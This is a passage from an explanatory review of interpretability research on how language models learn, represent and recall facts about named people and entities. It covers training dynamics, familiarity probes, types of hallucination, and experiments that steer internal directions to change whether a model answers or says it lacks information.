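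Allen-Zhu and Li also ran the models on the name alone and trained a probe to predict the six attributes. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that the fine-tuned models answered correctly. This is good evidence that varied training text makes a model associate attributes with the name. It is weaker evidence of enrichment, because both probes read the last layer at a token after the name. The model could have looked up the attributes at that token, using a vector at the name that only identified the person. The probes could also adjust the token embeddings slightly, which made them a little more flexible than an ordinary linear classifier.

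Attributes can still become attached to each other in varied text. In one dataset, the sentences were shuffled, but the university always came before the major and the employer before the city of work. The model predicted the second attribute in each pair much better once it had seen the first. Similarly, a model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides learned to link "Bellevue" with "WA" more readily than with the person from Bellevue.

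But a model doesn't need varied text about everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to learn from the celebrities to associate this kind of attribute with a name, and then to do the same for other people in similar texts.

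### A plateau before the first facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied when this association forms. They trained a model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on similar biographies. Each biography was newly generated, with randomly chosen wordings, sentences in random order, and the name in every sentence. For each person, the researchers reserved 5 of the 25 wordings of each attribute for testing, so the model couldn't score well by reciting memorized sentences.

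They compared the model's loss on the attributes with the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each value is but nothing about any individual. For an attribute with K equally likely values, that baseline is:

loss without individual knowledge = log K

With 500 possible employers, for example, it is about 6.2. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

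Training went through three phases. The model quickly learned the possible values of each attribute, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the model began to learn which person has which attributes, and at the same point it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen.

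Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau lasts until the model learns to attend back to the name. When the model predicts the wrong employer, training traces the error back through the network and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. The error reaches the layers at the name only through attention from later positions. If that attention goes mostly to other words, the MLP layers at the name get little signal for correcting their output.

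To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved its attention patterns at different stages. They then trained new models from scratch, each using one saved set of patterns throughout. The later in the plateau the patterns came from, the faster the new model learned, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention first focuses on words such as "works for", which identify the attribute but not the person.

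The model had learned to combine the tokens of a name within a few hundred steps, so slow detokenization didn't cause the plateau. During the plateau, the model developed attention from the answer's position to the name. The order of learning therefore partly reverses the three-step account of recall. A trained model enriches the name first and extracts the attribute later, but during training it seems to need a working way to extract attributes before it can learn much enrichment.

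### Common people, rare people and new people

Real texts mention some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the probability of the i-th most common person proportional to:

i^(−α)

At α = 0 everyone appears equally often, while at α = 0.7 the most common person appears about five times as often as the tenth. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeated exposure to a few people helps the model develop the attention patterns, which it can then use for everyone else. This may partly explain why celebrities helped in the earlier study.

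The disadvantage of showing some people less often in training is that the model takes longer to learn their attributes. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population gave better results than a fixed distribution, especially when there were many people to learn.

Adding people after training was much harder. Within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the model lost much of its stored knowledge about the original ones and learned very little about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A small MLP with no attention showed the same behaviour, which suggests that the damage occurs in the associations stored by the MLP layers.

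### Why the model learns the relation first

During the plateau, the model gives an answer of the right type, but not one specific to the person named. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a simplified transformer goes through such a stage. Their transformer has a single attention layer without softmax. Each prompt contains one subject token, one relation token and irrelevant tokens, and each relation has its own set of possible answers.

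When there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for the relations grow first, while those for the subjects stay close to zero. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a random capital. The relation weights grow first roughly because each relation appears in many more examples than each subject. In Zucchet's setup, a model might see six kinds of attribute but 64,000 people.

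Nichani and colleagues also trained the simplified model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss started at log 32, because there are 32 answers across the relations. It levelled off at log 8, when the model had learned to limit its guesses to the 8 answers that fit the relation, and then fell to zero. The proof requires at least 128 subjects in this case, so these stages can appear well outside the conditions it covers. A model with ordinary attention behaved similarly.

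The theory explains the order of learning, but not why a model would put attributes at the name. Accurate recall doesn't require this enrichment, even if deeper models often do it. Nichani and colleagues describe two one-layer transformers that recall every fact without it. In one, attention adds the subject and relation together at the end of the prompt, and an MLP layer turns the sum into the answer. In the other, attention raises the scores of all the subject's attributes and all the relation's possible answers, and the correct answer scores highest because only it belongs to both groups. Chughtai and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, where the outputs of subject heads and relation heads add up.

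### Mixing biographies with questions

Training on biographies and questions together, instead of saving the questions for later, also helps. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with everyone's biographies and the questions about half of the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. The model first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only later the biographies and answers for everyone else. However, questions made up 80% of the training examples, far more than in normal pretraining.

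To find the reason, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people (*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, 2025). One version of each model saw the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and the other saw them mixed together. A 2026 conference version of the paper, which was not peer reviewed, gives the results for each attribute. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on people whose questions it hadn't seen, with the attributes in the order they appear in the biography.

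| Attribute | Biographies first, then questions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Without mixing, accuracy falls as more text separates the attribute from the name. Blood type is an exception, probably because there are so few possible answers to guess from. Both versions had memorised the biographies almost perfectly.

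Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model forms similar vectors for the same fact in a biography and in a question. They compared the two vectors near the end of the network, just before the answer. For a person's job, 76% of pairs in the mixed version passed a similarity threshold that separated successful from failed recall, compared with 20% in the other version. However, they chose the directions for this comparison partly to make failures differ more than successes, so a clear threshold is less surprising.

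A second test avoids that problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear readout on vectors from questions, then tested it on vectors from both questions and biographies. Without mixing, it recovered far more facts from the biographies. Most of this gap disappeared when they cut the biography down to the name and the one relevant sentence. The model therefore seems to depend on the sentences that came before the attribute in the full biography, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found, and the question format is not the main obstacle.

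Mixed training doesn't necessarily put the attributes at the name, though. A classifier given the name and the relation did much better than one given only the name. For jobs in the mixed version, the name and relation gave 81.6% of the accuracy reached with the full preceding text, compared with 47.8% without mixing. These results fit a lookup that needs the relation at least as well as they fit enrichment. But the classifier used the last layers, so it could have missed attributes present at the name in the middle layers.

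### Do real training runs behave the same way?

Most of an invented person's attributes are independent of each other, whereas a real person's birthplace helps predict their language and university. The invented biographies come from templates or a language model, and in most of these experiments the model being studied is trained only on facts about these people. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with a billion parameters and 20 million people, also synthetic.

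The closest check on natural text comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public, and counted how often each subject appeared in the same stretch of text as its attribute. For each of about two dozen relations, such as a country's largest city, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map:

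o ≈ W · s + b

The vector s is taken at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute. Researchers used a map from s to o to edit s and checked whether the model's answer changed to another subject's attribute. A map built from only eight examples can't have memorised the other answers, so success suggests that the attribute is already in a simple form at the name.

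On average, the edits worked more than 90% of the time for relations whose subjects and attributes appeared together in training at least about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Reaching that number early or late in training made no difference. Success correlated more strongly with how often the subject and attribute appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared (0.66), so frequent mentions of a subject aren't enough if they rarely include the attribute.

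These thresholds are averages for whole relations, not the number of mentions that one fact needs. A model can also recall facts it has seen far less often. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing each star and its constellation together about 21 times, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The study also can't separate the effect of repetition from that of varied wording, since a fact that appears a thousand times in natural text usually appears in many wordings. The synthetic experiments can separate the two, and in them 1,350 repetitions of one wording had almost no effect.

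Other studies of real training runs support parts of the sequence. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that in OLMo 7B, the right person's name was often among the top ten candidates fairly early, but took longer to reach first place. This fits a gradual move from suitable answers to the correct one, but because there are far more than ten possible names, the model must already have known something about the subject when the right name entered the top ten. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recalled frequent facts more easily from early in training, and that this advantage grew. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that models kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout pretraining.

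Evidence from real documents also suggests that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at recalling facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on documents about particular entities for 100 epochs. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed. The model learned little about rare entities at any stage.

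*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that when synthetic biographies were mixed into web text, accuracy on them stayed near zero until the model was large enough, then rose quickly to above 60%. The share of biographies in the training data had a similar threshold, below which training for longer barely helped. Small models trained only on biographies may therefore learn facts that a model of the same size would miss if biographies were a tiny part of its training data.

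## How do the representations of known and unknown entities differ?

Morand and colleagues report that models can also represent multi-token names that did not occur in their training data, so an unknown person's vector isn't empty. Researchers have studied how it differs from a known person's by comparing the model's internal activity for the two kinds of name, mostly without intervening in it.

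### Known names produce larger MLP outputs

One difference appears very early. The Google DeepMind team took the single-token first names and surnames in their athlete dataset, combined every first name with every surname, and sorted the results into known and unknown names. They then measured the norm, or length, of each MLP layer's output vector in Pythia 2.8B:

‖m‖ = √(m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …)

Known names had noticeably larger norms, and the difference was already present in MLP 1.

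This comparison is useful because both groups of names are built from the same tokens, and a token's frequency can affect norms. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that in Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm of a token's embedding rose from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in 180 million to 1.11 for those that occur about once in 5,600. A famous name could therefore produce larger vectors just because its tokens are common. Recombining the names largely rules this out, but a first name that many athletes share, such as Michael, still makes up more of the known names than of the unknown ones. Some of the "unknown" combinations may also belong to real people, though the team's spot checks suggested that this made little difference.

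The difference also appears about as early as it could, since MLP 1 is the first MLP layer that can respond to the two parts of a name together. Pythia can recall most athletes' sports without this layer, so MLP 1 may only mark the name as familiar.

### What might the signal track?

A familiarity signal is any internal quantity that separates entities the model knows from those it doesn't. Such a signal could track at least four properties, which tend to occur together. A famous person's name often contains common tokens, the model has seen the full name many times, it has learned many facts about the person, and it usually answers questions about them correctly. The table shows how to separate these properties.

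| Property | What to expect if the signal tracks only this |
|---|---|
| Token frequency | It is the same for known and unknown names made of equally common tokens |
| Familiarity of the name | It differs between those names, but not between two equally familiar people about whom the model knows different amounts |
| Amount of knowledge | It differs between those two people, but is the same for every question about one of them |
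| Correctness of one answer | It differs between right and wrong answers about the same person |

The Pythia result is good evidence that token frequency isn't the full explanation. But the researchers compared only known names with unknown ones, so the result doesn't separate familiarity with a name from how much the model knows about the entity.

### Predicting how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to measure the amount of knowledge directly. Their probe, KEEN, predicts the share of questions about an entity that a model will answer correctly:

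y(s) = correct answers about s / questions about s

For example, Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the probe's target for him is 0.67. The researchers used 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on entities outside its training set.

To get the probe's input, they run the model on "This document describes" followed by the name. They save the vectors at the last token of the name from three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way through the network, which in Llama 2 7B are layers 23 to 25. They rescale each entry to lie between 0 and 1 across entities, then average the three vectors to get z(s). The prediction is:

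score(s) = σ(θ · z(s))

Here θ is the probe's learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Across six models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy, so they account for between a third and a half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Probes on the first few layers did worse, while probes on the last layers did about as well as those on the chosen layers. This fits the idea that information about the entity accumulates at its name, though probes on early layers could also do worse because the information there is harder to read.

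The probe also works for longer texts. Gottesman and Geva compared its predictions with FActScore, the share of claims in a biography written by the model that Wikipedia supports. Probes trained to predict this score reached correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 with it in two models. A probe trained only on the short questions still reached about 0.6, so it hadn't just learned which questions the dataset asks about which entities.

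The KEEN probe seems to usually capture something beyond an entity's popularity. The number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy on the questions, but raw page views are a weak baseline because a few entities get vastly more views than the rest. Using a logarithmic scale with a threshold raised the correlation for Vicuna 13B's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better in every other comparison.

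A variant of the probe uses the vectors' vocabulary projections instead of the vectors themselves, reduced to the 50 tokens that matter most to the prediction. This lowers the correlation to between 0.48 and 0.64, but makes the probe easier to interpret. In Pythia 12B, tokens such as "Players", "Senator" and "Statistical" raise the predicted accuracy, while fragments and numbers such as "lys", "dep" and "16" lower it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vectors of poorly known entities contain less information, and so project to less meaningful tokens.

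The same tokens seem to indicate a topic rather than a fact. Entities that score highly for "Players" include Aston Villa and the film *Moneyball*, and those that score highly for "Senator" include Chelsea Clinton, who has never been a senator. This could give the probe a shortcut. If the model does well on sport and politics in general, the probe can predict high accuracy for a football club without detecting how much the model knows about that club. Comparing entities of the same type and similar popularity would test whether the probe relies on this shortcut.

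Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence that the score follows changes in knowledge. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on questions about that entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. The probe and the entity's type stayed the same, so the topic shortcut can't easily explain the higher score.

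For 85 other entities, selected because their KEEN scores had held up after fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers then took the vectors at these names from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the network, bypassing most of the later layers. This restored accuracy almost to its original level. The information was still at the name, but the fine-tuned model had stopped using it properly, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly.

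KEEN also can't determine which answers are right, as Gottesman and Geva acknowledge. It gives George Washington one score, so even a perfect version would assign 0.67 to each of the 12 questions about him.

### Concentrated and dispersed activity

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, looked for a signal that needs no training. He studied four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He expected activity to be concentrated in fewer neurons when a model retrieves knowledge, and more dispersed when it has nothing to retrieve.

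He measured this in each MLP layer. If a(i) is the activation of neuron i, its share of the layer's activity is:

p(i) = a(i)² / Σ a(j)²

Two statistics summarise how evenly the activity is spread:

- inverse participation ratio = Σ p(i)², which is high when activity is concentrated
- entropy = −Σ p(i) · log p(i), which is high when activity is dispersed

If four neurons are equally active, for example, each share is 1/4 and so is the first statistic. Its inverse, 4, is the effective number of active neurons. If the activations are instead 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 9/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the effective number falls to about 1.7. A few neurons have extremely large activations for almost any input, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of values beforehand.

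He tested the statistics on 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented names. Each prompt asked in Polish who the person is and requested a one-sentence answer. The table gives the AUROC for the better of the two statistics in the best layer.

| Athletes compared | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.946–0.984 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.971–1.000 |
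| Obscure and invented | 0.699–0.824 |

Choosing the best layer and statistic inflates these numbers. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and invented names and repeated the selection, 5% of the results scored above about 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest score for obscure and invented names is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while the scores for famous names are far above it. Results for cities, writers and musicians were similar.

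The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is the most important because it involves only real names, so odd spelling in the invented names can't explain the result. Brzezinka treats the scores of 0.70 to 0.82 between obscure and invented names as an upper limit on the effect of spelling, since the models should know almost nothing about either group and any faint familiarity with the obscure athletes would only raise the scores.

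This limit doesn't cover every difference in the tokens, though. In the two smaller models, famous names average 3.2 tokens, while obscure and invented names average about 4, so comparing obscure names with invented ones misses the effect of length. In the two larger models, length barely separates famous from obscure athletes, but dispersion still separates them with an AUROC of at least 0.971. Famous surnames may also contain more common tokens. Using real names doesn't control for that, but recombining the parts of the names, as in the Pythia experiment, would.

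Two other details limit what the scores show about the name's representation. Brzezinka took his main measurements at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name, because rare tokens are more likely to distort the activations at the name itself. These measurements therefore reflect the model's state just before it answers. His AUROC also ignores the direction of the difference, so a high score alone doesn't confirm that activity is more concentrated for famous names.

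The signal was already strong in the smallest model, even though that model answered questions poorly. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. The strict standard required all five to be correct.

| Model | Athletes with five correct answers, strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
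| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict standard exaggerates the errors a little, because it could penalise answers that reached the length limit. But the smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A model can therefore recognise a name long before it can describe the person reliably. Familiarity may still grow with size, but distinguishing celebrities from invented people is too easy a test to show further improvement.

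Brzezinka found no reliable way to separate correct answers about the famous athletes from false ones. A linear probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but only nine athletes had false answers by the lenient standard, and the results for the other models were inconsistent. In the largest model, activation dispersion separated the answers no better than the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer.

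Brzezinka also gave Gemma-4 the same names. The signal was weakest for athletes and musicians, whose fame is mostly limited to Poland, and Gemma-4 described few of the athletes correctly. This suggests that the signal depends on how familiar the model is with a person, not just on which names the researcher chose.

Familiarity may be closer to a yes-or-no signal in some models than in others. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that probes separated real from invented entities in every model family tested. The probes' scores also rose with an entity's popularity in models adapted to Polish, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. A probe that separates real from invented entities therefore may not measure how well the model knows each one.

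Predictability is another possible confound, because the next token of a famous name is easier to guess. *Do I Know This Entity?* raises this problem for its sparse autoencoder latents that activate on known or unknown entities.

### False answers that look like recall

If familiarity and correctness are different, a model's internal states should sometimes look similar when it makes a mistake and when it recalls a fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In their example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born answers "Chicago", a city he is strongly connected to but was not born in.

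Researchers collected 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it relied on associations with the person. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

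Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers more than unassociated hallucinations did. At the name, the vectors for associated hallucinations and correct answers had about the same norm, while the norms for unassociated hallucinations were up to about 5% smaller. At the end of the prompt, the vectors for associated hallucinations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while the vectors for unassociated hallucinations formed a fairly distinct cluster.

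The researchers then trained probes to separate correct answers from each type of error, using vectors at the last token of the name from three consecutive layers, as KEEN does. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.

| Information used | Correct or unassociated error | Correct or associated error |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
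| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does, so the probe may rely largely on fame. Among the least popular people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. When both groups contain mostly well-known people, page views are useless and the probes are much weaker, though still somewhat better than chance.

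Part of the similarity arises because Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the name, so attention should carry as much information from the name as it does for correct answers. They acknowledge this, and the norms at the name are more independent evidence. The test also doesn't show that the model learned a real connection between the person and the false answer. For example, a model might infer a parent's nationality from the person's surname and then produce a name typical of that nationality. Blocking attention to the surname would change the answer, even if the model had learned nothing about the person. Associated errors are rare for obscure people, which suggests that this doesn't happen often.

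When a prompt begins with the name, the vector at the name is the same whatever the question, so a probe can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is correct. If a model is right about where Obama studied but wrong about where he was born, the difference must arise after the name. Cheang and colleagues mostly put the relation before the name, as in "The name of the father of", so their probes could in principle use the relation, but the probes still had difficulty with associated errors.

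A model can know the relevant facts and still answer incorrectly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists with two possible answers, and separately asked about the two facts needed to choose between them. One version of Claude got both facts right in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

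## Does recognising an entity decide whether the model answers?

A model's internal state can indicate that a name is unfamiliar even when the model goes on to invent an answer. KEEN and activation dispersion only read that internal state, so they can't show whether the familiarity signal affects the model's response. To test that, researchers strengthen or remove the signal and count how often the model refuses. A refusal here is a reply that the model lacks the information, not a rejection of the question as harmful.

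### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues searched the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B for a familiarity signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector x from the residual stream as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + a₃·d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one latent, each a is that latent's activation on the current input, and b is a constant. The autoencoder sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few latents are active at a time.

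The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, and asked the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, because a model can correctly guess some attributes of an unfamiliar entity, and the questions may not cover what it has learned about another.

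They then measured how often each latent was active at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For example, a latent that is active for 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. To find latents for unknown entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. A latent might score well just by responding to famous basketball players, so they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

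The scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents used for steering came from slightly later layers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), a later audit of the same two latents, places the known-entity latent in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent in layer 15.

The known-entity latent activates on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity latent activates on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the altered title "20 Angry Men". But on 283 songs released after the model's training data ends, the unknown-entity latent was active for only 53%, and the known-entity latent was active for 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%.

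The latents might also track how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues found negligible correlations on web text between the latents' activations and the probability the model gave each token. But the two latents are active on only about 0.5% of tokens, which keeps any such correlation small. If we treat a latent as either on or off, and assume tokens are a full standard deviation less predictable when it is on, the correlation is only about 0.07. Comparing known and unknown names of equal predictability would be a better test.

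### Steering the chat model

The researchers next steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question:

x(new) = x + α · d

Without steering, the model refused some of the 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of them, for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer after steering.

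The strength α was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual vector. To check whether any vector this large would have the same effect, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. In one published example, the unsteered model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it. With α at 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its output began with a stray fragment of a word.

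Removing the direction gives better evidence about the model's normal behaviour, because it doesn't require an unnaturally strong signal. Ferrando and colleagues changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction:

W(new) = W − W · dᵀ · d

Refusals fell substantially, so the model depends on this direction when it refuses. But the edit affects every layer and token, so it doesn't show that refusal depends specifically on the signal at the name.

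The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their directions control refusals in the chat model. Chat fine-tuning seems to have connected refusals to the distinction between known and unknown entities that the base model already represented. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

### Effects on attribute extraction

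The same directions also affect how much information the model gets from the name. Ferrando and colleagues identified attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, that extract an entity's attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". They attend more to the names of known entities than to the names of unknown ones.

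Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced this attention, while adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it. The researchers compared these effects with the effects of ten random latents. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B it beat only one, and the second-best latent worked much better.

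An unfamiliar name may therefore lead the model to extract less from the name's position and to refuse more often. The experiment doesn't show that the first effect causes the second, because the direction could influence attention and refusals separately. The comparisons with random latents also used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, well below the 400 to 550 used for refusals.

### Refusal as the default

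Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the second case, a group of "can't answer" features outweighed the features that promote the names of sports. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" group, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further activate the group, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

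For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate others that represent known entities and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". On this account, the model refuses to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name inhibits the "can't answer" features, so it doesn't have to detect that he is unknown.

Interventions supported most of this circuit. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part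 of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are ones where it worked.

Known-entity features had a clear effect in Claude, whereas in Gemma the unknown-entity direction had a much stronger effect than the known-entity direction. Different defaults could explain this. Recognition has to turn refusal off in a model that refuses by default, while a sign of unfamiliarity has to turn it on in a model that usually answers. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B is the second kind, since it often invents answers about places that don't exist.

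### Names the model half knows

The default-refusal account may also explain why models make mistakes about people they have heard of. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

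Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, while the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Suppressing these features for Karpathy eventually made the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name inhibited the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. The model then gave a plausible guess based on his field. This comparison involves only two people, but it fits the Bielik results, in which small models identified famous athletes and then invented their achievements.

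Other models may not work this way. If false answers occur because known-entity features inhibit a refusal, those features should be more active before false answers than before refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 autoencoder features for a common marker of wrong answers and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers represented the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer. For refusals, one feature promoted the opening word "As" and accounted for the causal effect. The autoencoder could have missed a known-entity feature, but the results don't support the idea that all false answers come from the same mistaken inhibition of refusal.

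### When detection doesn't give control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of Norlandia is, and 50 about real ones. Six readouts separated the two groups.

| Readout | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the name token's embedding | Input | 83% accuracy |
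| Linear probe | Layer 5 onwards | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| One MLP neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One sparse autoencoder latent | Layer 22 | Active for 88% of invented and 0% of real entities |
| Uncertainty among the top five words in the vocabulary projection | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |

The first row shows that the embedding's length separates most invented names from real ones before any layer has run, probably because invented names contain rarer tokens. The readouts in the other rows could therefore do well on these questions without any stored knowledge of the entity. However, the attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model's later signals seem to reflect more than whether a name looks invented.

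The researchers then tried to use these signals to make the model refuse. The average difference between its vectors for invented and real entities separated the groups perfectly, but adding that direction reduced refusals. Refusals did not change when they amplified the autoencoder latent by a factor of up to 50, or when they removed the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the groups.

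Only directions built from the output layer helped. Galeone and colleagues built one by averaging the output vectors for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused none of 50 real questions. The direction also separated invented from real entities, but it may reduce invented answers simply by making a cautious first word more likely.

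### What does the angle between the directions show?

Galeone and colleagues compared this detection direction with a refusal direction built from another set of opening words. The cosine similarity was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Across four models from three families, the similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20, which they call a consistent signature of the gap between detection and control.

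Some of that consistency could come from the word lists. Both directions promote "I" and subtract "The", but one promotes "It" while the other subtracts it. The researchers used the same lists for every model, so the shared words could produce a similar small overlap each time.

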